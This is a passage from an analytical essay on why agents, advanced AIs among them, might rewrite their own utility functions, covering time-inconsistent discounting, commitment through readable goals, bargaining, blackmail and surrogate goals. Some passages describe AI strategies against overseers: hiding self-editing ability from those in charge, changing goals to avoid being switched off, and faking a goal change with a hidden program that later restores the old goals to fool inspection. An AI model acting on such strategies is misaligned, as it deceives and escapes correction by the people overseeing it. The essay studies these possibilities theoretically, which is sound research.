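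On day 10 the agent would refuse to have its bias removed immediately, even for free, because it would then wait for 15 units, which it currently values at 7.5, instead of taking 10. The current-goal test has therefore produced opposite results at different times about removing the bias from the same choice. These results are consistent because the test always uses the goals the agent has when it receives the offer. Whether such an agent has reason to change its goals therefore depends on when it receives the offer.

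It is harder to decide which answer is better for the agent. O'Donoghue and Rabin acknowledge that a change of behaviour may benefit a person as judged at one time and harm them as judged at another. They usually prefer the long-run view, which is what the person would want if asked in advance. On that view the day-0 agent is right, but the day-10 agent has no reason to agree.

### Agents that don't foresee the reversal

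All this assumes that the agent knows on day 0 what it will do on day 10. Economists call such an agent sophisticated. A naive agent has the same preferences but believes that its later selves will share its present ranking. It expects to wait for the 15 units whether or not it accepts the rewrite, so it values both futures at 7.5 and wouldn't give up anything for the rewrite. On day 10, it takes the 10 units instead. Like Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent, it is wrong about which preferences will guide its later choices.

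A naive agent can lose all of its reward. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that gives equal weight to the current step and the next one and ignores everything after that. It can collect only one reward, which is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step the agent could get slightly more by waiting one more step, so it keeps waiting and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 would collect 3/4 at the third step. Game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead in the same way, though Lattimore and Hutter say that serious trouble seems rare in practice, presumably because few games reward delay like this.

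Foresight doesn't always help an agent that can't change itself. Suppose the present-biased agent has a third option of 24 units on day 12. On day 0 it values this option at 12, more than either of the others.

- The naive agent passes up the 10 units on day 10, since it plans to wait for the 24 and they are worth 12 to it. On day 11 it finds that 15 units now beat 24 tomorrow, and takes the 15.
- The sophisticated agent knows on day 10 that it would take the 15 on day 11. Those 15 units are worth only 7.5 to it, so it takes the 10 straight away.

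O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the general pattern, in which sophisticated people may give in earlier to an immediate reward because they know they will give in eventually. The sophisticated agent ends up with less, but it is the only one that sees any point in a rewrite. On day 0 it would sacrifice up to 7 units for one, the difference between the 12 it wants and the 5 it expects. Even on day 10 it would sacrifice up to 2 for a rewrite that started on day 11, because it could then hold out for the 24.

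People seem to be somewhere between naive and sophisticated. O'Donoghue and Rabin see the use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, because a naive person would never want fewer options. They also think people keep overestimating their future willpower. An animal may not need to understand its later reversals to guard against them, since Ainslie reports that pigeons and rats can learn to use devices whose only effect is to prevent those reversals.

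### How a trader could profit

Suppose the present-biased agent can trade rewards. It owns the 10 units due on day 10, and a trader owns the 15 due on day 11. On day 0 the trader offers to swap for a fee of 1 unit. The agent accepts, because it values its own reward at 5 and the trader's at 7.5. On day 10 the trader offers to swap back for another unit. The agent accepts again, because 9 units now are better than 7.5. It now has its original reward back but has lost 2 units in fees, and the trader can repeat the process with the next pair of rewards.

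The scheme works on a naive agent. A sophisticated agent would foresee on day 0 that it was going to swap back, so accepting would mean paying 1 unit now and getting 9 on day 10. That is worth 3.5 in total, while refusing is worth 5, so it refuses. It keeps its money but still ends up with the 10 units, although it would have preferred to wait for the 15.

The trader also risks a loss, because an agent that pays for the first swap and then removes its bias before day 10 will refuse to swap back, and the trader will have sold 15 units for 11. So the possibility of exploitation gives an agent a further reason to change only if it can foresee the exploitation, and an agent that can foresee it could instead decline the first trade.

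### Which ways of discounting are consistent

Strotz's result assumes that the agent uses the same schedule of weights every day and simply moves it forward. Lattimore and Hutter drop this assumption and let the schedule change as the agent gets older, as when people become less short-sighted with age. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent gives on day k to a reward on day t. Their theorem is that the agent's plans stay consistent in every possible environment if and only if, for each day k, there is a single number αₖ such that

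dₖ(t) = αₖ d₀(t) for every day t from k onwards.

Each later schedule must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the original one. Rescaling a schedule doesn't change the agent's ranking, just as multiplying a utility function by a positive constant doesn't.

The present-biased agent fails this condition. On day 0 it gives days 10 and 11 weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and on day 10 it gives them weights of 1 and 0.5. Day 10's weight has doubled while day 11's has stayed the same, so multiplying the first schedule by a single number can't produce the second. The proof in the other direction also relies on the changing ratio. Whenever the ratio between two days' weights changes, someone can choose a pair of rewards that the agent ranks one way before the change and the other way after.

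An agent can keep its ranking from reversing in two ways. It can discount each outcome by how far in the future it is, but then the discounting has to be exponential, as Strotz found. Or it can give each calendar date a fixed weight, using any schedule. For example, an agent is consistent if it cares equally about every day up to a set date and not at all about later days. An agent that always cares only about the next two steps can reverse its ranking because its horizon keeps moving.

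A time-inconsistent agent wants to fix its discount schedule to the calendar, because this preserves all of its present rankings. In Miller and Yampolskiy's formula for hyperbolic discounting, the rewritten agent weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the rewrite. With a rewrite on day 0, the 10 and 15 units are worth 0.91 and 1.25 on day 10, exactly as they were on day 0, so the agent waits. The agent also becomes steadily more patient. A hundred days after the rewrite, it gives today a weight of 1/101 and tomorrow 1/102, whereas the original agent would still give today twice the weight of tomorrow.

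Making a hyperbolic agent exponential would also make it consistent, but it would change some of the rankings that the agent now wants to protect. With Laibson's formula, however, setting β to 1 from tomorrow has the same effect as fixing the schedule, because the weights the agent gives on day 0 to successive later days already have a constant ratio.

Lattimore and Hutter also prove a limit on how much a nearly consistent agent can lose. If β is 0.99, δ is 1 and no day's reward can exceed 1 unit, the limit grows by about 0.01 units a day. An agent with such a slight bias has almost nothing to gain from a rewrite over a week, but it might gain a lot over many years. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that even a very small bias can do severe harm when an agent repeatedly faces the same temptation.

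### Reasons to leave the bias in place

A sophisticated agent may still keep its bias, and Miller and Yampolskiy list reasons why an advanced AI might. Its designers may have made its utility function impossible to edit, or it may dislike the change itself. It may have other ways to control its later choices. It may not want the people in charge to discover that it can edit itself. Editing also takes time it could use for something more urgent.

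The last reason comes from relativity. A discount schedule fixed to the calendar needs a clock, and clocks moving at different speeds run at different rates. If an AI sent a copy of itself to another star and back at close to the speed of light, less time would have passed for the copy, so the two would discount the future differently when they met. The problem is remote, and it doesn't affect the agent with β at 0.5 and δ at 1, which would treat all later days alike whatever its clock showed.

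The bias itself is a more ordinary obstacle, because a rewrite takes effort now and brings its benefit later, and present-biased agents put off such tasks. Suppose the effort counts as a loss of 2 units, and the rewrite can be made on any day and takes effect the next morning. On day 0 the agent would rather wait until tomorrow, because from today's point of view a loss of 2 units tomorrow counts as only 1. It can reason the same way every day until day 9, its last chance to influence the choice on day 10. Then it makes the rewrite, since the benefit of 2.5 still exceeds the loss. Without a deadline, an agent that is too optimistic about its future resolve might never make the rewrite.

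### Two meanings of "the same goals"

Whether this agent is an exception to goal preservation depends on what it means for the agent to have the same goals on day 10 as on day 0. It might mean that the agent ranks the same dated outcomes in the same order, so that it still prefers 15 units on day 11 to 10 units on day 10. Or it might mean that the agent still applies the same formula, which counts whatever happens now double and so reverses that preference on day 10.

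Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, explains why in terms of three properties that a set of preferences can have.

- Preferences are time consistent if the ranking of two dated options stays the same as the day of asking moves on.
- They are time invariant if the ranking stays the same when the day of asking and both options all move by the same number of days.
- They are stationary if, on a single day of asking, the ranking stays the same when both options move by the same number of days.

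Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. On day 0, the present-biased agent prefers 15 units on day 11 to 10 on day 10, but it prefers 10 units on day 0 to 15 on day 1. Its preferences aren't stationary, so as time passes it can't keep both its ranking of dated rewards (consistency) and the formula it used to rank them (invariance).

Strotz compares a person over time to a family of brothers with an estate. The eldest decides how to divide the income, and each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over. If every brother gives his own share double weight, they all follow the same rule, but each new eldest will want to undo the previous one's division. Whether the family's goals have changed depends on whether "goals" means the rule or the shares it produces.

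**If the goal is the dated ranking,** the agent's goal on day 0 is a fixed set of weights, 1 for day 0 and 0.5 for every later day. These weights will shift unless the agent intervenes. The rewrite prevents the shift and so protects the goal, much as Omohundro's error-correcting codes would. Goal-content integrity is then the agent's motive for the rewrite, and this case is not an exception to it.

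**If the goal is the formula,** it stays the same as time passes, because "now" in the formula always means the current moment. The rewrite replaces the formula with one that gives day 10 no extra weight when day 10 arrives. The agent has then given up a final goal because doing so served its present goals, so this is a genuine exception.

Bostrom's reason for goal preservation is that the future self should work for what the agent wants now, which fits the dated ranking better. A later self that has inherited the formula will take the 10 units, which the day-0 agent doesn't want. His argument therefore supports the rewrite rather than the prediction that an agent will resist every change to its utility function. An engineer who compared the agent's code on day 0 and day 1 would find that the agent had replaced its own utility function.

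Miller and Yampolskiy also conclude that the agent will want its present ranking to last. They argue that if it preferred its future preferences, it would already have them. They liken the case to Omohundro's credible threats, because an agent's future selves are in some sense other agents. The comparison is loose, because a new desire for revenge can't deter an opponent who hasn't found out about it, while a later self has the goals its earlier self gave it without needing to find out about them.

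To find out whether an agent's ranking reverses, we have to ask for it at two different times. Many experiments ask people on a single day about both near and distant rewards. A person who is impatient only about the near ones has non-stationary preferences, but she hasn't yet reversed her ranking. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* points out that if she keeps her original ranking when the distant rewards come close, no trader can exploit her.

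Halevy asked his subjects again later. At least half were time consistent, and about a quarter of those had preferences that weren't stationary, so they had kept their dated ranking and dropped the formula without any rewrite. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so present bias can't explain their reversals. Callender describes a later study in rural Nigeria in which reversals of this kind were associated with unexpected losses of income. Someone who takes the money early because she has just become poorer is responding to news, and her goals may not have changed.

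How often an AI system would face the problem depends on whether its goals refer to "now". Miller and Yampolskiy think that if an AI's utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, its preferences would almost certainly be time inconsistent, because most discount functions have that effect. Their argument is plausible only for a system that discounts by distance from the present. Omohundro's chess robot counts the games it wins, and a win next year adds as much to the total as a win today, so the passage of time alone can't reverse its rankings. A system that took its preferences from people would be more likely to have the problem, because it could inherit their impatience.

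## Can others read the agent's goals?

The present-biased agent wanted its goals changed because it couldn't rely on its later self. Other agents can also find it hard to rely on. They decide how to treat it by predicting what it will do, and if they can see its goals, they will use them to make the prediction. Changing its goals can then improve how others treat it enough to make the change worthwhile.

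### A promise that Alice has no reason to believe

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a game between an advanced AI and a person called Alice. Alice moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AI wants her to play Nice, so it promises her a reward if she does.

They give no payoffs, so suppose that Nice is worth 10 to the agent and the reward would cost it 4.

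| What happens | The agent gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 0 | 3 |
| Alice plays Nice and gets no reward | 10 | 1 |
| Alice plays Nice and gets the reward | 6 | 5 |

Alice and the agent would both rather she play Nice and be paid than play Mean, but they can't reach that outcome. Even if the agent fully intends to pay when it makes the promise, it won't pay once Alice has played Nice, because paying would only reduce its 10 units to 6. Alice can work this out beforehand, so she expects 1 from Nice and 3 from Mean. She plays Mean, and the agent gets nothing.

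Now suppose the agent adds a term to its utility function that subtracts 5 for every broken promise, and lets Alice see the new function. After she plays Nice, the agent scores 6 if it pays and 10 − 5 = 5 if it doesn't, so it pays. Alice foresees this and plays Nice. The agent ends up with 6 instead of 0 by its original utility function, so the change passes the current-goal test if making it lowers that utility by less than 6. Any deduction above 4 would have worked, because the agent gains 4 by breaking its promise.

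Threats fail for the same reason. The agent could threaten to punish Alice for playing Mean, but once she has, punishing her would use up resources and change nothing. Alice knows this, so she ignores the threat unless she can see that the agent would want to carry it out.

### How to make a false claim true

Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to software. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. He imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe his limit is $16,000. Since a true claim is easier to prove than a false one, Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true by binding himself to pay no more than $16,000.

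If the buyer wants the house only because it is close to work, he could lower its value to him by moving his business, but he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. He would do better to bet a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to him, so a seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

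The seller could undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer. If an agent changes its own utility function instead, the seller has no third party to pay, although the agent might later change its goals again.

Schelling also explains why anyone would want to be bound to a costly threat. A threat works by being believable, and if it works, nobody has to carry it out, so the more certain the punishment is, the less likely it is to happen. He suggests staking a reputation on the threat or handing the decision to someone whose salary depends on carrying it out. A person might also pretend to want revenge so badly that the cost wouldn't matter, though he thought this was probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. His later *The Art of Commitment* adds that looking fully rational and self-controlled doesn't always help to deter an enemy.

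To illustrate promises, he uses a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract. He also describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to free his prisoner. The prisoner would promise not to go to the police, but neither of them can find a way to make the promise binding. If the prisoner could visibly remove his own wish to see the kidnapper caught, the kidnapper could free him.

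### Would a selfish person choose a conscience?

People usually can't change their wishes on demand, but they may have wishes that serve the same purpose. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a self-interested person would want a conscience. He points out that a blush can reveal a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known as someone who blushes is a great advantage wherever people need to trust each other. In his model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes solve problems like Alice's, and the tastes that emerge are very different from the narrow self-interest that economists usually assume.

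Frank later extended the idea in a book, *Passions Within Reason*. According to *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012), guilt stops people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so. In the Alice game, guilt is the 5 units the agent subtracts for a broken promise.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) rejects the game theory behind Frank's account. It argues that he must rely on the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the idea that a rational person can be disposed to cooperate with similar people even when cheating would bring a larger gain. On the paper's revised account, emotions can still support commitments in assurance games, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating whatever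 the other does.

This objection is serious if the person still prefers to cheat and an emotion has to hold them back. It is weaker against an agent that has rewritten its utility function. After the rewrite, the agent in the Alice game scores 5 for cheating and 6 for paying, so it is no longer tempted to cheat. The remaining difficulty is showing Alice that the rewrite happened.

Omohundro discusses credible threats, an idea he credits to Shulman, and Bostrom describes social signaling. Both apply Schelling's and Frank's reasoning to agents that can deliberately choose their tastes. Bostrom adds that agents could enforce deals among themselves if they could change their goals flexibly and openly. He also mentions that goals can reveal other things about an agent. A new goal might therefore be worth having for the impression it gives, even if no one has asked for a promise.

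### Three conditions for a change

Miller and colleagues list three conditions that they expect to account for most cases in which an advanced AI would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better by its old utility function if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will interact with it.
3. Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition is essentially the current-goal test, and Miller and colleagues think it is probably necessary and sufficient. They include the other two because an agent can usually change its behaviour instead of its goals, which makes the first condition hard to satisfy without them. In their example of a case where changing behaviour isn't enough, a villain has a gun and a brain scanner. He will shoot his victim, and then destroy everything the victim values, unless he sees the victim's utility function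 change. The victim's best option is therefore to change it.

Whether the second condition holds depends largely on power. An AI that quickly became the strongest agent in existence wouldn't have to worry about how others treated it, and Miller and colleagues expect it to keep its goals. An AI that shares its world with a few agents of similar strength will probably change its goals somewhat, and fierce competition could lead it to change them much more.

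The second and third conditions describe the social exceptions well, but an agent can have reason to change even when neither is met. The present-biased agent would want its rewrite even if it lived alone and nobody could see inside it. So would an agent that was running out of memory. Miller and colleagues mention another case, an agent that gets utility directly from changing its utility function.

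### How clearly others need to see

So far, Alice has always been able to read the agent's goals. Suppose instead that she can read them only with probability q and otherwise plays Mean. The expected gain from the change then falls from 6 to 6q, which is 3 when q is 0.5 and 0.6 when q is 0.1. If making the change lowers the agent's payoff by 2 units, the agent should make it only if q is more than a third.

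A small chance of complete proof can help the agent when a weak hint would not. If Alice thinks the agent will pay with probability p, Nice gives her an average of 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. That is more than the 3 she gets from Mean only if p is more than a half. A hint that raises her confidence from 20% to 40% therefore gains the agent nothing, even if everyone it meets receives the same hint. But if one person in fifty gets complete proof that the agent will pay, the agent gains an average of 0.12 per game.

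Economists have found a similar contrast in models of how preferences spread through a population. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) presents a model in which people's preferences determine how they play, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences become more common. Nobody in the model chooses a utility function, but a preference spreads if having it raises a person's actual payoff, much as an agent adopts U2 if having it leads to better outcomes according to U1.

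If people can always see each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which rules out the kind of waste that Alice and the agent suffer when she plays Mean. If they never can, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could raise their own payoff by changing only their own behaviour. Such an outcome can be wasteful. Dekel and colleagues found that even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences perfectly can make some wasteful outcomes unstable. But Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that an almost uninformative signal, however often people receive it, destabilizes none of the strict equilibria, in which anyone who changed only their own behaviour would do worse.

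A broader result suggests that when others can see an agent's preferences, the agent can often benefit from changing them. *What to maximize if you must* (2007) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player because it changes how opponents play.

For example, suppose two firms each decide how much to produce without seeing the other's decision. Production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both care only about profit, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now the first firm visibly adopts a goal that adds 3 to its utility for every unit it sells, on top of its profit. The second firm expects it to produce more, so it cuts back to avoid driving the price down further. The first firm makes 6 units, the second makes 3, and the first earns 18. If the second firm couldn't see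 the new goal, it would still make 4 units, and the first would make 5.5 and earn only 13.75, less than the 16 it earned before the change.

This makes it hard to accept Omohundro's view that the exceptions are rare, at least for agents that deal regularly with others who can read their goals. But the result guarantees only that some distortion helps, and the gain may be too small to justify a rewrite.

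An AI could let others read its goals by showing them its code. Miller and colleagues suggest that agents unwilling to reveal everything could submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions, and an AI that wanted to convince others could rewrite its code to make its goals easier to find. An agent's actions also reveal its goals. It could hide them by occasionally acting against its own interests, but it would then achieve less of what it wants. If an agent has changed its goals, its earlier behaviour is a poorer guide to them, though others can partly predict the change if they know that the agent made it to influence them.

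Readable goals are most useful where behaviour is hard to check. Schelling's examples are a voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot and an employee who agrees not to steal from the stockroom. The buyer of the vote may have to pay according to who wins the election, and the employer may have to treat a certain amount of missing stock as theft. Neither would need such a crude substitute if they could read the other person's goals.

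### A taste for revenge

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being attacked and losing 20 units, so its expected loss is 10. If attacked, it would lose another 10 units by retaliating and recover nothing, so it wouldn't retaliate, and its enemies know this.

The agent then gives itself a desire for revenge and shows it to potential attackers. The chance of an attack falls to 5%. If an attack comes anyway, the agent loses 20 units from the attack and 10 from taking revenge, so its expected loss is 0.05 × 30, or 1.5. The change is worth 8.5 units by its original utility function.

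A taste for revenge that nobody can see makes the agent worse off. The chance of an attack stays at 50%, but the agent now loses 30 units in each attack, so its expected loss rises from 10 to 15. If enemies can read the agent's goals with probability q, the expected loss is 1.5q + 15(1 − q), which is less than 10 only if q is more than about 0.37. The promise to Alice was safer because if she failed to notice the new goal, she played Mean, and the agent's only loss was from the rewrite itself.

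Schelling observes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing the commitment, because carrying it out will hurt them both. An opponent who expects this may not take the threat seriously in the first place, especially if its wording leaves a loophole. An agent that has given itself a real taste for revenge won't look for a loophole, so its threat is more convincing. But it will also retaliate after an attack made by mistake, unless it wrote its new utility function carefully enough to exclude mistakes.

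### Why others will ask for proof

The agent gets 6 in the Alice game if it changes, but 10 if it pretends to change without Alice noticing, takes the benefit of Nice and keeps the reward. If Alice detects a fake with probability d and then plays Mean, the agent expects 10(1 − d) from faking, which is more than 6 when d is less than 0.4.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a story about an AI that wants only to make paperclips. Its programmers are thinking of turning it off. It considers promising to look after their welfare, but they would realise that it had no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. It also considers pretending to change its goals, but decides that they would be too likely to catch it. So it actually changes its goals, giving its programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if it were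 turned off.

A cleverer deception would be to change goals temporarily. The agent could install the new goal along with a hidden program that later restores the old one. Alice would inspect the agent and find that it sincerely meant to pay her, but the program would run before the payment was due. It would have to run automatically, because by then the agent would want to keep its new goal and to find and delete the program. In the story, the AI can't remember planting one, but it realises that its earlier self might also have given it false memories, so it uses a lot of computing power to search. The computing power used in such searches, and the suspicion behind them, reduce the value of changing goals.

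Miller and colleagues therefore predict that many kinds of AI will work hard to prove their changes are real, and that they may favour utility functions that others can check easily. They also note that an agent playing many games might keep its word to protect its reputation, which would make a new goal less valuable. But the ability to rewrite goals also makes reputation a weaker reason to keep promises. Suppose an agent saves 4 units by breaking a promise, then uses 2 on a rewrite that wins back everyone's trust. It is still 2 units ahead, so concern for its reputation won't stop it from breaking the promise.

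Even an agent that does nothing may send a signal. Miller and colleagues compare the choice to a spell that forces people to tell the truth, which anyone could cast on themselves before a first date, a trial or a business meeting. If everyone knew about the spell, a person who declined to cast it would look dishonest.

Suppose 60% of the agents that Alice meets already keep their promises, but she can't tell which. She expects 3.4 from playing Nice, so she trusts them all, and an agent that cheats her gets 10. Then a reliable way to prove one's goals becomes available, and all the honest agents use it. Alice can now tell that anyone who doesn't is a cheat, so she plays Mean against them. The cheating agent can rewrite itself and get 6, or refuse and get 0. It has a good reason to change, but it is still worse off than when nobody could prove their goals and it got 10.

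### When a new goal backfires

If everyone knows that an agent can't lie, it may also be unable to keep a secret. In another of Miller and colleagues' games, the agent has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who isn't sure will raid the surrounding fields. Suppose the agent loses 100 units if the attacker destroys the castle and 20 if the attacker raids the fields.

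If the agent can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so the attacker can infer from silence that the castle is weak. The agent loses nothing half the time and 100 units the other half, an average of 50. If everyone knows that the agent is willing to lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says about the castle and always raids the fields, so the agent loses 20. Rewriting the agent to be perfectly honest would therefore increase its average loss by 30 units and fail the current-goal test. The rewrite would pass if the agent lost more than 50 units in a raid on the fields.

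The agent in the Alice game needs only a narrower change. A dislike of breaking promises is enough to make Alice trust it, and the agent can still mislead an attacker about a castle. But the narrower the new goal, the more closely others have to inspect it to be sure it covers their case.

Visibly adopting a stubborn goal can help an agent in a negotiation, but it can backfire if the other agent does the same. Two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they can't agree. One visibly adopts a utility function that ranks any share below $80 as worse than nothing. The other can then get $20 or nothing, so it takes the $20. But if both have adopted this goal, each insists on $80 and both get nothing.

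Suppose two ordinary agents would split the money equally, and an agent has to choose its goal before it knows whether its opponent will be stubborn. If the chance of a stubborn opponent is p, a stubborn agent expects $80(1 − p) and an ordinary one expects $20p + $50(1 − p). Stubbornness is better as long as p is less than 0.6. If the opponent has already visibly committed itself, the agent should stay ordinary, because it would then get $20 instead of nothing.

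Schelling found the same pattern in an imaginary society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The first person to make an offer with those words wins. If people bargain by letter, both sides can send binding offers before receiving the other's, which leaves them with no deal. A person who can't receive messages has an advantage, provided the other side knows it, because no letter can stop him from committing himself.

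Miller and colleagues don't try to predict which goals an AI would adopt to improve its bargaining position. Those goals would depend on what negotiations the AI expected and what it knew about negotiating.

### Blackmail and changes under duress

Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do 50 units of damage unless the agent pays 30. If the agent believes the threat, it pays. But the agent could have visibly changed its goals beforehand, so that it dislikes paying blackmailers as much as losing another 40 units. Paying would then be as bad for it as losing 70, which is worse than the 50 units of damage, so it would refuse. A blackmailer who knew this would have no reason to threaten it.

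Schelling advises someone who expects a threat to commit himself first, because becoming stubborn does no good once the other side is committed. If the blackmailer is already bound to carry out the threat when it meets the agent, the agent loses 50 units by refusing instead of 30 by giving in. Suppose the agent would otherwise certainly face the demand, and let x be the chance that the blackmailer is already bound. Adopting the dislike in advance is then worthwhile if 50x is less than 30, that is, if x is below 0.6.

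The agent also has to define blackmail. Miller and colleagues point out that a café won't hand over a latte unless the customer pays $3.95, and nobody would want a utility function that treated this as extortion. An opponent who demands $80 of the $100 is harder to classify.

One danger is Pascal's mugging, in which someone threatens an enormous harm that the victim thinks almost impossible. For example, a stranger tells a paperclip maker that he will destroy 10^15 paperclips unless it gives him 100 paperclips. If it thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it, its expected loss from refusing is 1,000 paperclips, so it hands over the 100. Miller and colleagues suggest that it might publicly adopt a desire for revenge on people who make such threats, or stop caring about the very unlikely disasters they threaten.

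If the agent hasn't protected itself in advance, it may have to change its goals under duress. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* describes a paperclip maker kidnapped by a stronger AI that wants it to preserve ecosystems instead. The captor can read its source code, so the paperclip maker can't just pretend to switch goals. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy any paperclips it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will make 10^17 paperclips and look after them while the two machines preserve ecosystems elsewhere, so the paperclip maker promptly obeys.

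Whether this is a misfortune depends on how many paperclips the machine would have made if nobody had kidnapped it. If it could have made 10^16 by itself, the captor has increased the total tenfold. If it could have made 10^18, it has lost nine tenths of them and would have done better if it had been visibly unable to obey such orders. The current-goal test gives the same answer in both cases, because by the time the machine hears the ultimatum, it can no longer go back to making paperclips on its own. Functional decision theory, whose supporters aim partly to make agents immune to blackmail, seems to recommend refusing.

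Omohundro describes similar bargains for systems that have lost a war or committed crimes. Suppose a system loses a war that would have been worth 100 units to it, by its original goals, if it had won. Its conqueror can destroy it, leaving it with 0, or let it survive with new goals that give some weight to the old ones, leaving it with 30. If the rewrite itself takes away 5 units, the system is still 25 units better off accepting than being destroyed.

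The conqueror wants the defeated system to have new goals, rather than just promise obedience, for the same reason that Alice didn't trust the original agent. The defeated system would keep its promise only while it was weak. A criminal system that agreed to obey the law would also have less reason to do so after its release. Both systems can offer something better than a promise if others can verify that their goals have changed, but if nobody can, the conqueror may decide that destroying the defeated system is safer.

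Omohundro's impoverished system is different because the marketer may be able to check whether it promotes his products. He would have reason to pay extra for a new goal only if he couldn't watch the system closely or expected it to technically do its job while selling very little.

### When others care about the goal itself

Alice cares about the agent's goals only because she can use them to predict what it will do. Bostrom's category of social preferences covers people who care about the goals themselves. Suppose a patron likes the idea of a machine that loves beautiful chess, and offers the chess robot 30 extra games if it becomes one. At a 60% win rate, the robot can expect 18 more wins. If its new love of elegant moves makes it lose 5 games it would otherwise have won, it still has a net gain of 13 wins.

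The robot has to convince the patron, so this case resembles the others. But some agents want another person's wishes to come true whether or not that person finds out. A woman whose late father hoped she would learn to love music might try to do so for his sake. No one rewards her, and her father can't observe the result. Miller and colleagues' third condition therefore doesn't apply to her, but the change still serves something she already wanted.

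Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to frustrate someone's preferences. For example, if a collector wants to capture only machines that care about art, a machine could protect itself by ceasing to care about art. By the current-goal test, this makes sense only if captivity would be worse for the machine than giving up art.

### Surrogate goals

An agent could redirect an attack instead of deterring it. To do this, it adopts a surrogate goal, a new goal chosen so that enemies will threaten something the agent didn't originally value. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maker that expects to meet hostile agents. It visibly changes its utility function so that the creation of green paperclips harms it enormously. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which gives it more of what it originally valued.

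Suppose an enemy has the resources to melt 1,000 paperclips or to make 1,000 green ones. Under the new utility function, each melted paperclip lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit and each new green one lowers it by 2, so the enemy makes the green ones. Under the original function, the agent has gained 1,000 paperclips instead of losing 1,000.

How much the agent gains depends on the details of its new goal. If it came to hate the existence of green paperclips, it would melt them as soon as the enemy left, and the gain would disappear. If it hated only their creation, it would have no reason to melt them. But it would still want to stop anyone from making them, so it might waste resources defending itself against attacks it would have welcomed under its original goals.

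Blackmail is another problem. The original agent would have given up at most 1,000 paperclips to stop the enemy from melting 1,000, but with its new goal it would give up as many as 2,000 to stop the enemy from making green ones. An "enormous" dislike of green paperclips could therefore make it a much more attractive victim. Making each green paperclip only slightly worse than a melted one would be safer, because this would still redirect the attack but would hardly raise the ransom.

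The enemy also has to care about hurting the agent as it is now. An enemy that hates paperclips will melt them whatever the agent wants. An enemy trying to frighten other paperclip makers that haven't yet changed their goals will also melt paperclips, since making more wouldn't frighten those makers.

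## Where would repeated changes lead?

The current-goal test compares one proposed goal with the present one. After a change, the agent uses its new goals to judge the next proposed change, so it may accept something its original goals would have ruled out. It can have a good reason for every change and still end up working against what it first wanted.

### The paperclip and thumbtack alliance

Miller and colleagues imagine one machine that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about thumbtacks. They would do better as allies, but neither has any reason to trust the other. So each visibly adopts a new utility function that weights paperclips and thumbtacks equally.

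Suppose each machine working alone would make 100 of its own product, and the two as allies would make 150 clips and 150 tacks. The paperclip maker gains 50 clips by its original goal, U1, so the change passes the test if making it means giving up fewer than 50 clips.

The allies then meet a powerful third machine that likes tacks and detests clips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. If they do, the three machines will make 400 tacks and no clips. A war would leave 60 of each.

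| Outcome | Clips (value by U1) | Tacks | Value by U2, half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each machine works alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The alliance continues | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| The allies join the third machine | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| The allies fight | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Under their new goals, the allies value joining at 200 and fighting at 60, so they join. The former paperclip maker now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It agreed to both changes, and each passed the test at the time.

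With these numbers, the third machine didn't need to threaten the allies. Joining is worth more to them than the 150 they would get if everyone left them alone, so they would have accepted a friendly invitation. The weakness is in U2, which adds the two products together, so enough tacks can make up for losing every clip.

The first change was different because it was an exchange. The paperclip maker gave up half its concern for clips, but the thumbtack maker took on the same amount. Miller and colleagues call this a "conservation of preferences" and think it partly offsets their general conclusion that AIs will be willing to change their goals. When the allies join the third machine, no machine takes on the concern for clips that they give up.

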